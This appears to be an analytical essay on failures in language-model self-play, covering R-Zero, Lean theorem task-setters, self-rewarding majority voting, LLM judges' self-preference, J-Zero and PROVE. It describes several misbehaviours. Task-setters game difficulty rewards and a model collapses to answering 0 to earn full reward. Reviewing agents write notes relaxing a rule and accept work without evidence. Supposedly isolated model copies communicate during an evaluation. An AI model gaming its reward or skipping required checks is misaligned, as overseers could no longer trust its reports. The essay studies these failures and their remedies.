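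Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero for *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* and found that its questions got worse. Their variety, measured by distinct pairs of words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, mainly because the questions had become extremely long. The solver also got more of them wrong, which would look like progress if one measured only difficulty.

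Yu and colleagues addressed this by showing the task-setter up to five human-written examples at a time. They also mixed human questions into the solver's training and trained it on questions of medium difficulty. Using 5% of a 232,000-question dataset, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. The task-setter's questions stayed steady in length and variety.

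Reliable answers might not have prevented R-Zero's decline. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), which trains a model on formally verified programs, calls formal verification "a sound, non-exploitable training signal", but Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that sound answers do not guarantee useful questions. Their solver proves theorems in Lean, whose compiler checks every proof. Their task-setter, which has separate weights from the solver, writes simpler theorems related to ones the solver has not yet proved.

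When only difficulty determined its reward, the task-setter learned to write convoluted theorems. More than 80% of its conclusions were several alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% in the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver received more theorems that it could learn from, and its proofs were valid. The only fault was in the choice of theorems, which helped the solver with the targets less than simpler ones did.

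Bailey and colleagues added a frozen *guide*, a copy of the original model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. The new theorems stayed close in style to the target problems. After 200 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter solver had proved more target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The guide contributed less than this result suggests. Using fitted curves, the researchers predicted that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and such predictions varied by about 1.1% when they refitted the curves to part of the data.

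Freezing the task-setter also prevents it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered all the tasks the frozen model produced and ran out of new ones. This setup did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than both versions in which the task-setter learned. Evidently, a task-setter that exploits its reward to some extent can be more useful than one that never learns.

Pu and colleagues studied whether better rewards or better task filtering does more to prevent collapse. A single four-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs gave the same output without errors. They varied the filter and both rewards, and repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language whose programs always have exactly one output.

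| Task-setter's reference | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | None | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
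| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination of rewards worked when the filter was on. Without it, the solver's accuracy on Python fell almost to zero, even when the true output determined both rewards and the roles had exactly opposed payoffs. The training data filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on formatting details, which no solver could predict reliably. Such programs cannot exist in the tiny language, where the same rewards left accuracy near its starting level and accuracy collapsed only for solvers rewarded for agreement.

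Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than rewards. Their filter is also an outside check on the two roles, so I would say instead that information from the Python executor helped more when it reached training through the filter than through the reward. Letting 5% of the rejected programs through the filter widened the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out problems barely moved at that level, so developers who watched only that score would have missed the early warning. Held-out accuracy fell to 0.4% when 40% got through.

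More puzzlingly, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the task-setter's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this task-setter wrote cleaner programs, so the solver's answers could converge more easily. They also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with this explanation. The comparison is between two runs, so the difference in speed may not need an elaborate explanation.

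Even with the strict filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. Towards the end of training, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's proposals qualified for the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a separate requirement that tasks suit the solver's current level. Loosening the filter moderately did not raise the share that qualified, and the strict filter gave the best final accuracy. *Search Self-play* (2025) tries to get useful tasks by combining competition with cooperation. One model both sets and answers questions that require web searches. The two roles compete over whether the solver finds the answer, but cooperate to make the question answerable by a solver given retrieved documents.

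The quality rating of Kuba and colleagues is a similar compromise. Without it, some runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when no one had asked for code. A task-setter with the opposite payoff has a reason to look for requests where Python scores badly, but it can't find those where a user would dislike a Python answer unless the reward model also gives that answer a low score. Kuba and colleagues report that the rating let training continue more or less indefinitely. With another reward model, the rating made little difference on an instruction-following benchmark, where the trained model beat the original on 40.6% of prompts with the rating and 40.1% without it.

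### Models that grade themselves

A solver that earns reward by matching its own most common answer is grading itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on human-written mathematics problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem and earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the most common one.

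At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the largest and hardest of three problem sets, accuracy on held-out tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. Accuracy then collapsed, as the model began to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward and its KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time.

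Self-grading can help and then fail. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 analysis of self-rewarding training, proves that a majority reward pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often. Suppose the model's most common answer is correct on 70% of problems, where it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other problems, its most common answer is wrong, and it answers correctly 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 51%. If it learns always to give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70% without any new information, but it now gets the other 30% of problems wrong every time.

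Beyond that point, the model can still raise its reward on problems where it is unsure, most easily by giving the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a three-billion-parameter model doing this after 846 steps of such training. Asked how much sugar a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a physics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts earned full reward because they all ended in 0.

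The correct answer appears in the working, so ignorance cannot explain this. Collusion cannot explain it either, because there is no second party. The attempts never communicate, and they agree because one policy produced them all. That policy has one objective and counts as one agent, which has found an exploit in its own reward.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a few problems with known answers to decide when to stop training early. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews other safeguards, including a slowly updated teacher and a method that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. Having a second role supply the reference answer does not help much. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no inherent reason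 to trust a task-setter's solution over a solver's when both use the same weights.

Language models that judge text have a related bias, known as *self-preference*. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Models fine-tuned to recognize their own writing more accurately also favoured it more strongly. Later that year, Wataoka and co-authors found that judges overrate any text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so much of the bias may come from familiarity rather than from a model deliberately favouring itself.

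If familiarity is the cause, a policy that trains against a copy of itself gains reward for writing in a style it already prefers, even if neither role recognizes the other. A fixed judge also limits the policy to the distinctions that judge can draw. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge alongside a task-setter and a solver.

A judge trained on its own scores could reinforce its own biases. Chu, Jeon and colleagues instead label their training pairs by how the model produced each answer. In one kind of pair, they rank the solver's answer above the task-setter's answer to the same question, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, they rank an answer assembled from the solutions to smaller subtasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

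They checked these assumptions using an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge. The solver's answer won 87.9% of its comparisons at the start and about 66% later, as the questions became harder. The assembled answer won only 21.1% in the first round, so most labels favoring it were wrong at first, and the useful signal came from the labels favoring the solver's answer. By the fourth round, the assembled answer won more than half of its comparisons, and eventually 70% to 80%.

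| Training of a four-billion-parameter model | Average on tasks with checkable answers | Average on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a learning judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. The version of J-Zero with a frozen judge matched it for three rounds and then levelled off. The checkable tasks are the more reliable evidence, because a learning judge could pull the solver towards answers that other language models rate highly. On those tasks, training the judge adds a smaller gain of 1.7 points. Labels that do not depend on the judge's ratings can apparently keep a closed system of models from settling into its own errors for some time, even when many of the labels are wrong.

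### Reviewers that stop reviewing

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) studies pairs of agents that share a policy and review each other's work, in a game that Shi and co-authors designed. In each of ten episodes, each agent solves its own task and then accepts or rejects its partner's solution. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. A log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents can send only about 1,000, so the rules always require them to reject.

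After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the facts. The partner's work is correct 87% of the time, and a verdict that matches earns 10 points. Accepting without evidence therefore earns an average of 8.7 points, and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents keep notes between episodes, in which they gradually persuade themselves not to follow the rule. Of 100 Qwen agents in the original study, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, both agents accepted without evidence in 65.0% of episodes.

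Punishing wrong acceptances more heavily is an unreliable remedy. Suppose that accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is not, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. If the partner is correct with probability $p$, blind acceptance pays better whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 11 for a partner that is right 87% of the time and 36 for one that is right 95% of the time. Agents therefore have less incentive to check each other as they get better at their tasks.

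Luo and colleagues instead trained the policy with rewards for following the rule. Without the complete log, the policy lost a point for accepting and nothing for rejecting, regardless of which verdict was correct. With the log, it earned a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. Joint acceptance without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, and the agents solved their own tasks about as well as before. Once the log had arrived, they still accepted work as often as the original model did, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

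Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, and it fits the broad definition, in which two checkers both score well while the checking suffers. But one of their experiments suggests that the agents were not accepting each other's work in exchange for the same treatment. When they paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent kept withholding its acceptance and the untrained agent carried on as before. An agent making such an exchange should have changed its behaviour. A simpler account is that each agent learned separately, from the same feedback, that checking was not rewarded.

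Agents with the same weights can influence one another during a task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated copies of a model had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation. Although this was not a training run, it indicates that copies can act as many agents with separate information and also coordinate as a group. Counting the distinct networks is therefore not enough to determine how many agents there are.

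### Collusion or a shared blind spot

Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. Two copies of a model can have the same blind spots before any joint training. Suppose that a solver gets 20% of its answers wrong. A verifier with unrelated weaknesses might miss one in ten of these errors, so 2% of all answers would be wrong but approved. A copy of the solver, which has the same blind spots, might miss nine in ten, raising that share to 18%. The copy would approve the same errors from any solver, even though it would seem to be colluding with this one.

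Changing the verifier's partner could help distinguish a blind spot from learned collusion. Researchers could collect a set of wrong answers from the verifier's partner and a second set, with the same kinds of error, from a model it has never trained with. A verifier with a blind spot should miss the errors in both sets about equally often, and should have done so before joint training began. If the pair has learned to collude, the verifier should become more lenient during joint training, mainly towards its own partner. Rewording the answers to remove any private signal while keeping the errors should then make it stricter again.

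CycleGAN is the best-supported case of collusion by this standard. One generator adds a signal to its output whose only purpose is to help the other, and a little noise removes the benefit. The two generators do not share weights, so collusion can occur between separate networks. The evidence that model judges favor their own text fits a blind spot better than collusion, because they also overrate predictable text from other writers.

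Most failures in language-model self-play need neither explanation. Bailey and colleagues' task-setter learned to produce convoluted theorems, which earned high rewards, while its solver kept producing valid proofs. The solver didn't have to tolerate or be mistaken about anything. Each role exploited or satisfied its own reward, and both rewards were compatible with useless work. Calling this collusion would draw attention to the relationship between the roles, but the fix that worked was changing one role's reward.
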